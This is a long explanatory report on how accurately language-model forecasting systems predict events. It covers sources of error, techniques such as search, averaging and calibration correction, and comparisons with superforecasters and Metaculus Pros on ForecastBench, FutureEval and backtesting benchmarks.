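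Other surprises came from facts that already existed when the predictions were made. Lola did much better than predicted, partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. When asked at nine how close she felt to her mother, she had picked "not very close", the lowest of four options. That answer grouped her with children whose homes were far less violent, an example of Hayek's complaint that statistics hide important details.

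Interviewers who look for a cause after the event will usually find one, so these stories can't show how much of the total error comes from each source. The team reduced this risk by not telling the lead interviewer each child's grades. The missing facts differed from child to child, and the team found no short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

More data doesn't reliably reduce error either. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), the working paper behind the study, explains that adding children to the data reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding facts about each child lowers irreducible error but can raise learning error, because there are more patterns to learn from the same number of children. The Challenge had 12,942 facts per child and 2,121 children to learn from.

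A Dutch contest tested how much it helps to ask people directly. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. One data set came from government registers covering nearly 6 million people, and the other from a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382. Models were judged by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the people who had a child without flagging too many who didn't. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76.

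Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates the survey model's F1 score. But when the researchers applied both models to the same people, the survey model still made smaller errors. Its main advantage was that the survey had asked people whether they intended to have a child. A simple model using only that answer scored 0.64, and the best models got substantially worse without it. Intentions are private information that no register records, and asking a small sample a few questions improved the forecasts more than records on millions of people did.

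The Dutch study also estimated the minimum error due to chance. The researchers simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions determined births, apart from luck in conceiving, pregnancy loss and failed contraception. A model that knew all three factors could score only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey data, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. The best real model scored well below that, so the simulated luck explains only part of its error. Sivak and colleagues warn that their estimate could overstate the role of chance, because genetics or environment may one day predict some of what they treated as luck, or understate it, because they left out chance events in people's jobs, health and relationships.

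### What the World Cup showed

Wang and colleagues' World Cup study gives similar evidence about language models, using matches whose results could not have leaked. The six models searched the web before each match and received a file on both teams, with squads, recent results and injury news. The files for the 48 teams nearly doubled in length during the tournament, but the models became less accurate towards the end.

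| Round | Matches | Models' picks that were right | Matches where the bookmaker's favourite won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group stage | 72 | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Round of 32 | 16 | 86.5% | 81.2% |
| Round of 16 | 8 | 52.1% | 75.0% |
| Quarter-finals | 4 | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Semi-finals | 2 | 8.3% | 0% |
| Final and third-place match | 2 | 8.3% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues argue that accuracy depended on how lopsided a match was, not on how much was known about it. The round of 32 still paired strong teams with weak ones, whereas the semi-finalists were close to equal. The later matches had a p near the middle of the range, where p(1 − p) is large, and more information on each team did little to change p. Over the whole tournament, the models picked the right result (win, draw or loss after 90 minutes) 63.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for always backing the bookmaker's favourite.

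The figures for the last rounds rest on very few matches. In the semi-finals, 8.3% means one correct pick out of twelve. If each favourite had a 45% chance of winning within 90 minutes, both would fail about 30% of the time, so this result was unremarkable. The fall in the round of 16 may not be all chance, since the models did worse there than the favourites, though the gap amounts to fewer than two matches out of eight. Because the closest matches had the longest files, the study can't show what the files contributed. Measuring their contribution would require forecasts of the same match with and without the file.

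The study also scored picks rather than probabilities, so nobody can calculate the three parts of the error from it. The models predicted only 8 to 14 draws when there were 27. That counts against them, but a draw is seldom the single most likely result, so a forecaster who always picks the most likely result should pick few draws.

Two other studies of the tournament fill some of these gaps. *WorldCupArena* (2026), which is separate from *WORLDCUP ARENA*, found that web search did not consistently improve match predictions and that models could be wrong together about the same favourite. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) did collect probabilities. Its four models named the same likeliest result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. This is consistent with bookmakers and models both having used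 most of the useful information in the public evidence.

The models did much better on questions about the tournament as a whole. Before the first match, each of Wang and colleagues' six models correctly named 10 or 11 of the 12 group winners. Winning a group depends on several matches, so one lucky goal matters less than in a single match.

### Why the parts are hard to measure

We can never observe the true probability of an event. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that we know only what happened in the single timeline we have access to. Satopää and colleagues give the example of the statistician Nate Silver's forecast that Hillary Clinton had a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. We will never know whether that was a good estimate. Some forecasters are consistently more accurate than others over many such events, which would be impossible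 if their probabilities were meaningless, but this is evidence about their average accuracy, not about any one forecast.

Low accuracy alone also doesn't show what caused a forecast's error. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports that the best of several algorithms explained about 1% of the variation in how long individuals lived. The algorithms used basic social and demographic facts, and a doctor who had examined these people would surely have known more, so the result doesn't show that length of life is almost all chance.

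The reasoning part is the easiest to study, because it is the only part that differs between two forecasters with the same information. Chance and missing private information add the same amount to both forecasters' expected error, so the difference between their expected scores is exactly the difference in their reasoning error. This shows which of the two reasons better, but not how far the better one is from p. Lundberg and colleagues use the most accurate entry in the Challenge to approximate the best prediction possible at the time. That is reasonable when very different methods give similar results, as in the Dutch contest, where simple and elaborate models had similar scores and missed many of the same births. Agreement among language models is weaker evidence, because they learn from much the same text and may make the same mistakes.

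Estimates of missing information have the same problem. Suppose that over several hundred questions insiders score 0.09 and the best outside forecasters score 0.21. Studies of insiders and informed traders generally have to treat a gap like this 0.12 as the value of private information. But if a stronger model scores 0.15 next year from the same public documents, at least half of the gap came from poor reasoning. The insiders may also have reasoned imperfectly, in which case their 0.09 overstates the error due to chance.

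## How does a language model turn public information into a probability?

A forecasting system can reduce only the error from poor reasoning. It may never find the relevant page or may misread it, and its forecasts may be biased or noisy. Engineers have developed a remedy for each of these problems. They measure how much a remedy helps with an ablation, in which they remove or change one component, keep the rest and compare the scores.

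### One question, step by step

Metaculus gives "How many vehicles will Tesla deliver globally in Q1 2026?" as a typical question from its spring tournament. Suppose a system receives it on 27 March 2026, four days before the quarter ends. The published figures below are real, but the system's forecasts are invented.

The system first splits the question into smaller ones that are easier to look up. Deliveries equal the number of cars Tesla builds minus the change in its unsold stock. The system can also split sales by region, because Europe and China publish figures during the quarter. Forecasting production alone would not have been enough, because Tesla built 408,386 cars that quarter, about 50,000 more than it delivered.

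The model's training data ends months before the forecast date, so it has to search. It finds that Tesla delivered 418,227 vehicles in the previous quarter, a figure repeated by Octagon AI, a vendor of AI research reports. It also finds the analysts' average of 365,645, which Alvarez (2026) had reported the day before in *TSLA*. It might also find a betting market, such as the one on Accrue, which at one point gave a 26% chance of fewer than 350,000 deliveries.

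Next, the system filters its search results by relevance and date. A search for Tesla's first-quarter deliveries also returns RyanBeck's question from a year earlier, on which the crowd expected 357,000. A system that mistook this for a current forecast would have come within about 1,000 of the right answer by luck. Real programs do confuse dates. For *Programming Prescience* (2026), Dhawka, Wilson and Head interviewed 15 people who had built prize-winning forecasting programs, and one person's program had treated a date in the coming weeks as already past.

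Researchers who test a system on past events need a much stricter date filter, since an article published after the event could contain the answer. Search engines' date limits are unreliable because publishers update old pages.

The system then needs a base rate, a starting estimate from similar past cases. Here the choice matters a lot:

| Starting point | Implied deliveries |
|---|---|
| Same as the previous quarter | 418,227 |
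| Same as the first quarter of 2025 | 336,700 |
| First quarter of 2025, reduced by the 8.6% fall in Tesla's annual deliveries | about 308,000 |

Carmakers' sales vary with the season, which favours using the year-earlier figure. But *Elon Musk's Tesla surrenders EV sales crown to BYD after worst quarter* (Hetzner, 2025) described that quarter as Tesla's worst in nearly three years, so there is little reason to reduce the figure further. The analysts' estimates then raise the forecast to about 365,000. The crowd missed by about 20,000 a year earlier, which is a reason to keep the range wide.

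Metaculus asked for a full range of probabilities, but a yes/no version makes the last steps easier to follow. Suppose the system runs five times and gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 that deliveries will pass 350,000. The average is 0.74. Deliveries did pass 350,000, so the average has a squared error of 0.068, while the five separate forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.075. Whatever the outcome, averaging reduces the error by the variance of the forecasts, though a single run can still beat the average.

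Finally, the system corrects its calibration. Many models give probabilities too close to 0.5, and one common correction raises the odds to a fixed power. With a power of √3, about 1.73, a forecast of 0.74 becomes 0.86 and the score improves to 0.02. If the same five runs had averaged 0.58 for passing 360,000, the correction would have raised the forecast to 0.64 and worsened the score from 0.34 to 0.40, since deliveries reached only 358,023. Over many questions, the correction improves scores if the model's forecasts really are too close to 0.5, and worsens them if the model is already overconfident, as DeepSeek was on the cancer trials.

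### Revising a written belief

In an ordinary search loop, the model accumulates pages of results, and important details can get lost among them. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried to prevent this with the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, a system that makes the model keep a running summary. After each search, the model writes down a probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. It then chooses its next search or submits a forecast, with a limit of ten steps. The final forecast is the average of five independent runs.

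Murphy shows one run on whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The model started at 0.5 and dropped to 0.05 after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 0.65 after finding President Trump's order and Google Maps' new label. After several fruitless searches, it concluded that the site used fixed map images, which take years to update, and submitted 0.28. The other four runs missed the map images, and the average of all five was 0.57. The site did not display the name in time, so the squared error was about 0.32 for the average and 0.08 for the run that took the map images into account. Averaging reduces noise, but it can also dilute the forecast from the one run that found the decisive fact.

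The ablation tested models on 400 ForecastBench questions and scored them with the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 50. Adding the written belief raised the index of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.0 points, from 70.2. On questions from forecasting sites and markets, the gain was 5.3 points, which corresponds to a fall in the Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained 2.0 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained nothing and may have done slightly worse, and Murphy doesn't know why.

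On the market questions, the typical spread between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs fell from 0.094 to 0.030. If the spread was similar on every question, this drop explains at most about a tenth of the improvement, because noise of 0.094 adds only about 0.002 to the score of a five-run average. The summaries may also have led to better searches, but the experiment couldn't test this.

Despite its name, the system doesn't apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Murphy also tested versions that do. In these, a model rated how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and the formula combined the ratings. On 80 questions with identical evidence, the best version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the written belief and 63.1 for the starting estimates alone. One difficulty is that several articles often repeat the same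 fact, and the formula counts each as separate evidence unless its weight is reduced.

These tests used past questions, so later information could have leaked in and inflated the scores. Murphy filtered the search results by date, had a model reject pages that contained later information, and blocked the sites that settled the questions. A second model checked 1,377 results that had passed the filter and flagged 21 (1.5%). In a separate analysis of 12 versions of the system, differences between versions explained 2.7% of the variation in scores, and differences between questions explained 62%. Every method Murphy compared did about as well as a coin toss on stock prices.

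### Ten researchers and a supervisor

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model research the question separately, and each chooses its searches based on what it has already found. A supervisor, also a language model, reads their reasoning, identifies disagreements and runs further searches to settle them, for example by looking up a base rate. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor reports high confidence in it, and the average of the ten forecasts otherwise. It then applies the √3 correction.

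Alur and colleagues tested each component on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Version | Brier score | Error that the change mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 | |
| Three searches chosen in advance | 0.1174 | Missed public information |
| Searches that build on earlier results | 0.1140 | Missed public information |
| Supervisor added | 0.1125 | Factual mistakes in individual runs |
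| Average of ten, with calibration correction but no supervisor | 0.1076 | Bias towards 0.5 |

A single run with search scored 0.1182, so averaging ten runs improved the score by about 0.004. Most of that improvement came from the first five runs. The choice of search provider also mattered. With a weaker provider, three searches chosen in advance scored 0.1217, barely better than no search. This may explain why earlier studies found that searching didn't help.

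The evidence for the supervisor is less convincing. The complete system also scored 0.1076, so the supervisor may add little once the correction is in place. A supervisor that read the ten forecasts without searching scored 0.1168, worse than a plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. In Murphy's preliminary tests, a similar supervisor that could search also did worse than the plain average. Murphy also found no clear overall gain from correcting Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration, so the √3 correction should be tested before it is used on another model.

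Search made a much larger difference on live questions. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the system each night on open prediction markets, hiding the prices from it. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Without search, the model's knowledge was out of date, and it did worse than if it had answered 0.5 every time. The sample is small, but the answers could not have leaked because the markets were still open, and a gap of this size is unlikely to be luck.

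### Training on how events turned out

Researchers can train a model on past outcomes instead of building better tools around it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, each answer earns a reward based on what happened, and training makes answers like the better-rewarded ones more likely. This requires many questions with known answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models write such questions from news reports, including one that asks who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

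The models drafted 745,000 questions from about 248,000 articles, and filtering left 52,183. More than 40% of the questions that passed the early checks contained their own answer. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the wording. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions produced better results than training on 30,000 questions from which they had removed only the leaked answers.

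The reward was hard to design because a Brier-style score gives the model little incentive to answer hard questions. The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. As with the ordinary Brier score, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true belief. If it believes its answer has a chance c of being right and reports c, its expected reward is c². For a hard question with c = 0.1, this is only 0.01, slightly more than the zero it would get for giving up. In about 40% of cases, the trained model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero.

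Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding one point for a right answer. The expected reward for the same guess rises to 0.11, so guessing becomes worthwhile. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still can't raise its expected reward by misstating its probability. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

The finished model has only eight billion parameters, but on 302 new questions it had a better Brier score than OpenAI's open model with about 120 billion. The smaller model still benefited from news. Giving models five short extracts from articles published at least a month before the answer raised accuracy by 9–18%. Turtel and colleagues found with yes/no questions that this kind of training can reduce bias and improve the use of evidence. But newspapers sometimes report events late, so some of the test questions may have been easier than genuine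 forecasts.

### What the tournament surveys add

Outside the laboratory, most evidence on what works comes from Metaculus, which surveys the people who enter its tournaments. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) estimates that good scaffolding, meaning everything built around a model, improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in models. This holds only for current models, and scaffolding can't bring a much weaker model up to the level of the best.

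Metaculus also found that the number of research sources predicted success better than the use of any particular search provider. Prize winners used about 1.7 sources on average, and other entrants used 1.0. Both findings are correlations. People who connect a second news service to their program may also spend more time on it, pay for a better model or check its output more often, any of which could explain their higher scores.

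The spring 2026 Metaculus survey, which compared 33 traits of about 40 programs with their scores, shows how weak such evidence can be. Four traits were significant at the usual 5% level, when luck alone would produce one or two, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlation with score, 0.42, was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. The correlation for the number of research sources was 0.19, which could easily be chance. Programs that averaged several forecasts scored slightly worse than those that didn't, and programs that pushed their forecasts towards 0 or 1 also did worse. The controlled tests of averaging are much better evidence because they change one thing at a time.

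In the same tournament, the average forecast of the best two to ten programs did better than the top program alone, but adding weaker programs made the forecast worse.

More elaborate designs often don't improve forecasts enough to justify the added complexity. Dhawka and colleagues interviewed one builder whose program combined 54 forecasts for each question and another whose program weighted eight forecasts by adjusted confidence scores. Both programs were among the weaker ones in the group. A builder with a top-five program had concluded that elaborate additions usually did worse than using the model without them.

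### Facts that nobody has published

None of these methods reduces the error that comes from missing private information. Everyone who works from public sources shares that error. If ten runs use the same public record and none of them finds Tesla's internal count, averaging their forecasts won't add that information.

Tesla's deliveries in the second quarter of 2026 show how close a forecast from public evidence can come to the actual figure. In late June, FutureSearch's *Tesla deliveries in Q2* (2026) forecast about 430,000 to 432,000 deliveries, with a 91% chance of more than 400,000, based on strong sales in Europe and China and cars left over from the first quarter. Two days later, FutureSearch raised its estimate to the high 430,000s, citing European registrations that were up 46% to 90% from a year earlier. Analysts expected 406,024, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Delivery Consensus*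 (2026).

On 2 July, Tesla (2026) announced 480,126 deliveries. FutureSearch's forecast was closer than the analysts' but still more than 40,000 too low. Misreading the registrations and not knowing how fast Tesla was clearing its stock may both have contributed to the miss, but we can't tell how much each mattered from one outcome. The analysts' estimates had a standard deviation of only 14,922, and the result was about five standard deviations from their average. Forecasters who use the same public evidence can agree closely and all be wrong, so a system that judges its uncertainty by how much its runs differ will often be overconfident.

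Private facts reach the public record indirectly. Each Tesla registration, for example, reflects a sale that the company knew about first. Informed traders move prices, and companies disclose problems in filings to regulators. A job advert may reveal a new product line, and an employee may leak a memo. A system that searches widely can use this information once it is public.

The builder of one forecasting program told Dhawka and colleagues about a question that depended on how many cities a web page would list. The program counted 29 on a map, saw that the page was last updated in 2022, and found on LinkedIn that its author had changed jobs at about the time the updates stopped. Nobody had announced that the page was abandoned, but the program concluded from these two public facts that nobody was likely to update it, and gave a 90% probability to 29.

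Other facts are public but hard for a program to collect. Some are in interactive dashboards that search engines don't index. One builder of a forecasting program, trying to predict the price of plywood, found that Home Depot made its current prices hard to collect automatically. Better tools can give programs access to such facts, and more sources may help for the same reason.

The system could find evidence of the foundry's broken furnace in an advert for an emergency repair or a local newspaper report. If it finds none, it can only base its forecast on the usual rate of late deliveries.

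## On which questions do language models match the best human forecasters?

On questions about public events that resolve within weeks or a few months, the best systems now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters and Metaculus's Pros. These forecasters are the fairest comparison because they work from the same public record and read it best. The systems matched them on questions about data series, such as share prices, before matching them on questions about one-off events. Too few questions written years before their deadlines have resolved to compare systems with people on them.

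### Likely parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has two kinds of question. The institute generates dataset questions by filling in templates with data from public databases, including Yahoo Finance for share prices and ACLED for armed conflict. A typical one is whether a figure will be higher on a given date than it is now. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and more often concern a single event, such as an election.

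AI systems matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May 2026. In July the institute reported that four submissions were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on both kinds of question combined. The best came from Cassi AI, two from Elon Musk's xAI and one from Google DeepMind. For each system, the institute calculated the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system were as accurate as the superforecasters. This probability was 41% for Cassi's system, 16% and 15% for xAI's and 14% for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually call a gap real only if the probability is below 5%.

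The institute could not show that the superforecasters were better, but this does not establish that they weren't, because a system that was truly a little worse would often produce a figure like 14%. The case for Cassi's system is stronger, and on market questions alone it ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before.

Specialised systems have stayed at that level since. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economics writer Harford (2026) gives autumn scores on the Brier Index, where a perfect record scores 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best specialised systems 68.8, both equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097. Ordinary people averaged 62.8 (about 0.138), and language models without special tuning scored just above 61 (about 0.15).

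The distance between 68.9 and 100 doesn't show how much better a forecaster could be, because some of the error is chance and nobody could score 100. A flawless forecaster who faced only events with a true chance of 0.7 would score 54. Harford finds 68.9 a long way from omniscience, and remarks that a forecaster would also get that score by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all happened.

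Market questions were the last type on which language models matched superforecasters. After the index was introduced, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so competes with AI systems, noted that superforecasters led the nearest system on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 (*What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*). By July, superforecasters no longer led.

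Index values published on different dates don't reliably show a trend, because the anchor for the scale can move. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's market scores, the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months for this reason, while their underlying adjusted score stayed the same. The same analysis found that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the market price they had seen, so it is unclear how much of their skill was their own.

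### A human benchmark from 2024

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024, and the systems now answer different questions. The institute has promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. Until those results are out, comparing the systems with the superforecasters depends on estimating how hard each set of questions was.

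Suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 on their questions and a new system scores 0.12 on later ones. The two are equally good if the later questions were harder by 0.02, but if they were harder by only 0.01, the system is worse by 0.01, about a quarter of the gap between superforecasters and ordinary people. Small errors in estimating difficulty can therefore change the comparison, and the institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

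Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main objection and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment Project research found that teams consistently do better than individuals, so the 2024 scores probably understate what superforecasters can do together. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the institute's caveats support part of it.

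A reader of the post by Bastani and colleagues raised the opposite complaint, that ForecastBench compares each system with the median of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member and so harder to match than a typical superforecaster. Both complaints are right, since pooling separate forecasts improves accuracy but doesn't replace discussion. Cassi's system also pools the forecasts of several models, so the comparison at the top of the table is between two pooled forecasts.

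Good Judgment also doubts whether the market questions test judgment. The institute's examples include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records settle both. Public records settle nearly every well-written question, including those about elections, so that alone doesn't make a question easy. But by late July the daily temperatures would nearly settle the July question, and a system that can fetch them needs little judgment to answer it. A lead on market questions is therefore weaker evidence of skill at forecasting wars or changes of government than the label suggests.

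In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Another problem is that, with many entrants, a model could beat that score by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one respondent's warning that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

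Suppose 20 systems are all truly worse than superforecasters by one standard error. Each has a 16% chance of scoring better anyway, and if their luck is independent, the chance that at least one does is about 97%. Real systems share some of their luck because they answer the same questions, which lowers the figure, but first place in a crowded table is still weak evidence that a system is better than superforecasters. The dataset results are more convincing because 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary table in July, though the top three all came from one company, Torchcast.

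The results also over-represent questions that resolve quickly. A system can appear on the preliminary table about ten days after its developers submit it and on the main table after 50 days. Good Judgment noted early in 2026 that the longer-range questions had not yet resolved, so neither the models nor the human forecasters have yet shown an advantage on them.

### Pros against programs

Metaculus avoids relying on an old human benchmark by giving people and programs the same new questions in the same season. Its FutureEval tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026 with 173 programs and 297 scored questions. A panel of ten Pros answered 99 of them, which Metaculus had drawn largely at random. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so Good Judgment's complaint about superforecasters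 working alone doesn't apply. The programs could not see the Pros' forecasts and had only the last 90 minutes to submit their own.

To avoid rewarding luck when choosing which programs would represent AI, Metaculus ranked them on the questions that the Pros did not answer. It then compared the top ten, as a team, with the Pros on the questions both teams answered. On a yes/no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

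The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the outcome that happened. If the programs gave it b and the Pros gave it h, the programs score 100 × ln(b/h). Suppose the programs give an event a probability of 0.7 and the Pros give it 0.8. If the event happens, the programs score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ −13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ +41, because they gave that outcome 0.3 and the Pros gave it 0.2. An average of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the Pros did better.

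The last column of this table converts each season's average into the probability that the programs would typically have given the true outcome when the Pros gave it 0.70.

| Season | Programs' average score | 95% interval | Programs' equivalent of the Pros' 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.63 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.59 |
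| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.57 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.69 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.70 |

In mid-2025, Metaculus saw no sign that bots were catching up with the Pros. A year later, in *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment could still cite a large lead for the Pros in every comparison Metaculus had published. Wilson (2026) published the first comparison with a small gap on 2 September 2026, reporting the spring results on Metaculus in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

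Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a still smaller gap on 1 December. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. The summer interval in the table, which is derived from that figure, is wide enough that either the Pros or the programs could be six points ahead. Chance could also easily explain the small change from spring to summer. The large improvement came between the middle of 2025 and the start of 2026.

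About a hundred questions a season is too few to settle which team is better. The spring interval extends 3.6 points on each side of the average, and its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. Narrowing it to one point on each side would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 seasons at the spring rate, and the systems would change many times in that period.

The Pros and the programs can also forecast differently even when the average difference in their scores is near zero. In spring the Pros outscored the programs on 64% of the questions, but many of the programs' wins were larger. One would expect this if the Pros were slightly more confident, though other patterns could produce the same figures. For example, a Pro team at 0.90 gains about 6 points over programs at 0.85 when the event happens, but loses 41 when it doesn't.

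Individual Pros still do better than individual programs, even though their teams nearly tied. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every program. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. The Pros could read each other's forecasts before submitting their own, so each Pro's forecast may already reflect the group's thinking. The programs worked separately and had more to gain from pooling. In spring, the best program alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten programs scored around −2, according to Metaculus.

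These scores come from specialised systems. Metaculus's own programs, which use a short prompt and a single search service, had reached the top ten in every earlier season, but the best of them came 18th in spring 2026. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a Metaculus chart on which the best ready-made model, as of May, was approaching the site's crowd forecast but remained far behind the Pros. Alexander later estimated that ready-made models were about six months behind specialised ones (2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). A company that types its question into an ordinary chatbot may therefore not get a forecast as good as a Pro's.

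### Numbers, yes/no questions and lists of options

Metaculus also broke the spring comparison down by type of question.

| Type | Shared questions in spring 2026 | Programs' score, Q2 2025 | Programs' score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 27, of which 21 continuous | −23.2 | +3.47 |
| Yes/no | 63 | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −32.9 | −5.02 |

The programs lead on numeric questions, such as what the average price of petrol in the US will be in April. This fits the results on ForecastBench, where systems caught up first on data series. Forecasters do well on both kinds of question by finding the latest figures and working out how far such figures usually move in a month.

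But the samples are small, and Metaculus warns readers not to give the split much weight. With only nine multiple-choice questions, one question can produce the whole deficit. For example, if the Pros gave the right option a probability of 0.40 and the programs gave it 0.25, that question would score −47 and lower the average by 5.2 points.

Part of an advantage on numeric questions can come from how forecasters enter their answers. For example, the number of aircraft Airbus delivers in a month must be a whole number. Some builders have had their programs put all the probability on whole numbers, which raises the score without any better idea of the answer. People who draw their forecasts on a screen can hardly do the same. Metaculus converts such questions to a different format when it notices them, so this probably explains little of the +3.47, but it shows why a small lead of this kind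 needs checking.

### The Metaculus Cups

AI systems also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal public tournament. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that a system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, partway through the summer Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places. One called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588. The autumn Cup has no final result yet because it runs until 1 January 2027.

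De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, but compares the Cups to exhibition matches. Anyone may enter, nobody selects matched teams, and the final order depends on a limited number of questions, so several systems near the top in one season might have been lucky. Luck is a less likely explanation for Cassi's and Mantic's systems, which were in the top five of the summer Cup and also in FutureEval's top ten in spring.

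De Neufville's account of how the systems forecast is more informative than the rankings. For a question about Ethiopia, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the electoral board's PDF files. For another question, it followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. This material was public, but few human forecasters would have had the time or language skills to read it. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

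De Neufville says that top human forecasters already rely on AI to find information, so models similar to the ones the Pros were competing with may have helped with some of their recent forecasts. A new superforecaster round on ForecastBench will have the same problem. The scores won't measure unaided human skill if participants use AI, but banning it would mean the scores don't measure how superforecasters now work.

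### Why tests on past events are weaker evidence

ForecastBench, FutureEval and the Cups all use events that haven't happened yet. The research group Epoch AI notes that this removes the risk that a model has seen the answers in training. Developers also test systems on past events to get a score immediately instead of waiting months. The reliability of those scores depends on how well the tests keep the answers from the model.

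The choice of questions can reveal an answer, as can training data and updated web pages. Suppose a test set contains only resolved questions, and one asks whether two countries will sign a treaty before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the question could have resolved already only if they had signed.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built a test called FABench to limit these problems. Its 287 questions have a forecast date of 1 July 2026, which is later than the training data of every model tested. The models could search an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before that date. They could also search the live web, but another model first checked whether each page's contents had been public by 1 July. This checker did not see the question or the answer. In an earlier benchmark, a checker that knew the answers had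 wrongly removed a forecast of some award nominations because the forecast turned out to be right.

The checker withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. When it reviewed 3,087 pages again with more effort, it found 14 that had passed although they revealed later information, or about one in 220. An agent that reads 20 pages for a question would have roughly a 9% chance of seeing at least one such page, though the page might have nothing to do with the question. Careful screening therefore leaves a low level of leakage. Also, people or programs that could see the outcomes wrote some of FABench's questions, which may have affected the choice of questions.

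Without search, the most accurate model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 55.0 on the Brier Index, only five points above the score for always answering 0.5, which suggests that none of the models had memorized the outcomes. Search raised scores by 3.4 points on average, and the top five models reached 57 to 58. Models that read more pages gained more. Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points.

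FABench has no human forecasters, so it can't show whether models match them, but it does show what current systems still get wrong. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 0.5. When the researchers traced the failures, they found models that relied on unofficial reports over newer official statements, followed a public consensus that proved wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case. Trusting an old report over a new statement is poor reasoning that a better system could avoid. Following a consensus that proves wrong is harder to classify, since a careful reader of public information would sometimes have done the same.

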